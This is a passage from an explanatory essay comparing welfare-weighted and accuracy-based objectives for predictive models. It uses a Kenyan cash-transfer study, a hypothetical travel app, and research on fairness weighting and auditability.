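A planner with a mild or moderate aversion to inequality would pay a larger share of the biggest gainers than of the poor. One who values the poorer person's dollar 20 times as highly would mostly pay the poor. Under Nash welfare, with everyone's consumption shifted to avoid negative numbers, the planner would pay 43% of the poorer half and 78% of the biggest gainers. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting only the poorest isn't attractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". In a 2022 working paper version, they had reached the stronger conclusion that this was generally unattractive even for highly redistributive planners.

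The gap in gains is uncertain. When the researchers let an algorithm choose which facts to use, the gains were $397 for the biggest gainers and $308 for the poorer half. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from $241 in favour of the biggest gainers to $65 in favour of the poorer half. The result also depends on what the planner counts as utility. With income in place of consumption, 45% of the poorer half were also among the biggest gainers, so the two aims conflicted less. On an index of food security, there was some evidence that poorer households gained more, though the researchers think this index partly reflects household size.

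Payments can also affect neighbours, for instance when recipients spend money at local shops. Earlier research on the same experiment estimated that each dollar paid out raised local economic activity by about $2.50. These effects would change the ranking only if paying some kinds of household helped neighbours more than paying others. The researchers found no clear sign of that, but their data were poorly suited to detecting it.

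Haushofer and colleagues stress that they studied one programme in one place. A government could give cash to the households that gain most from it and use other programmes to remove the barriers that hold back the poorest. A planner who judges each programme separately would miss this option.

### The case for measurable objectives

The Kenyan data also show how a planner can do harm by pursuing welfare with a poor model. The researchers repeated the analysis with ordinary linear regression, which analysts have often used to target aid. The half of households with the largest predicted gains were predicted to gain $821 each on average, but actually gained $351. The households that the regression ranked as poorest gained $335. People in the first group consumed about $750 a year, compared with $517 in the second. A planner who trusted the regression would have passed over poorer people for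 an extra $16 per household, which is well within the margin of error.

The travel app's developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose the developer thinks that the same 20 users have flights to catch, but the 20 real travellers are spread evenly among the other 80. Model A is right about 19 of the real travellers and 65 other users, so its total welfare is 255. Model B is right about 15 travellers and 63 others, for a total of 213. The developer would have done better to ignore the estimated values and maximise accuracy.

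Accuracy is also easier to check. An auditor with new records can count a model's errors without asking what anybody values. A person refused a loan because a model wrongly recorded her as bankrupt can point to the mistake. No similar check can verify that a correct prediction is worth 10 points to one user and 1 to another. A company that can choose the points freely can therefore justify almost any model. In the original example, it can justify A by setting v below 1.6 and B by setting v above 1.6.

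This is a strong argument against welfare weights that nobody outside the company can see. It is weaker against weights that the company has to publish and defend, because maximising accuracy also means choosing weights. An auditor can confirm that model A is right about 84% of users, but this doesn't show that a traveller about to miss a flight should count the same as someone on a day trip. Engagement can be measured too, and the experiments on social media feeds show how far it can diverge from what users want.

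Planners can also test many claims about welfare on new data. The charity in Kenya had paid a random selection of villages, so the researchers could compare predicted gains with actual ones, and they found that the regression was wrong. Such a test can show whether a group gained as much as a model predicted, but not what a particular household gained. It also can't settle how much a planner should care about inequality, though the planner can calculate how the decision changes with the answer, as Haushofer and colleagues do. These experiments are expensive, and a small programme may have to rely on measures of poverty that are cheaper to check.

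Another defence of accuracy is that engineers could predict the facts as accurately as possible and leave policymakers to decide what to do with the predictions. This works well if the model reports reliable probabilities of everything that matters, because policymakers can then apply their own weights. It works less well if engineers predict the wrong fact, such as who will pass an exam instead of who would gain from help. It also fails if the model is too simple to be right about everyone. By the time policymakers receive model A, for example, the engineers have already decided that the travellers will suffer more errors per head than others. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that research on fairness in machine learning began because developers needed to build social aims into training itself.

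A perfect forecast of who will pass an exam doesn't create more tutoring places or show who should get them. People may also change their behaviour once they know what the model rewards, which can make a forecast wrong even if it passed every test on old data. Some people expect the gap between accuracy and welfare to shrink as predictions improve. Rosenfeld and Xu take this view seriously and admit that they "may be proven wrong", since language models gained many unexpected abilities from training to predict the next word.

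A developer with rough estimates of people's values can also compromise between accuracy and welfare. In their experiments, Sadi and colleagues gave each user a training weight of (1 − α) + αv, where v is the user's value. The objective is plain accuracy at α = 0 and welfare at α = 1. In the travel app, the 20 travellers get a weight of 1 + 9α, and B overtakes A once α is above about 0.07, so even a little trust in the estimated values changes the decision. This helps if the developer has identified the travellers correctly, but otherwise even a cautious α leads to the worse model. The developer would do better to focus on finding out who has a flight to catch, since the exact value of a correct prediction matters much less.
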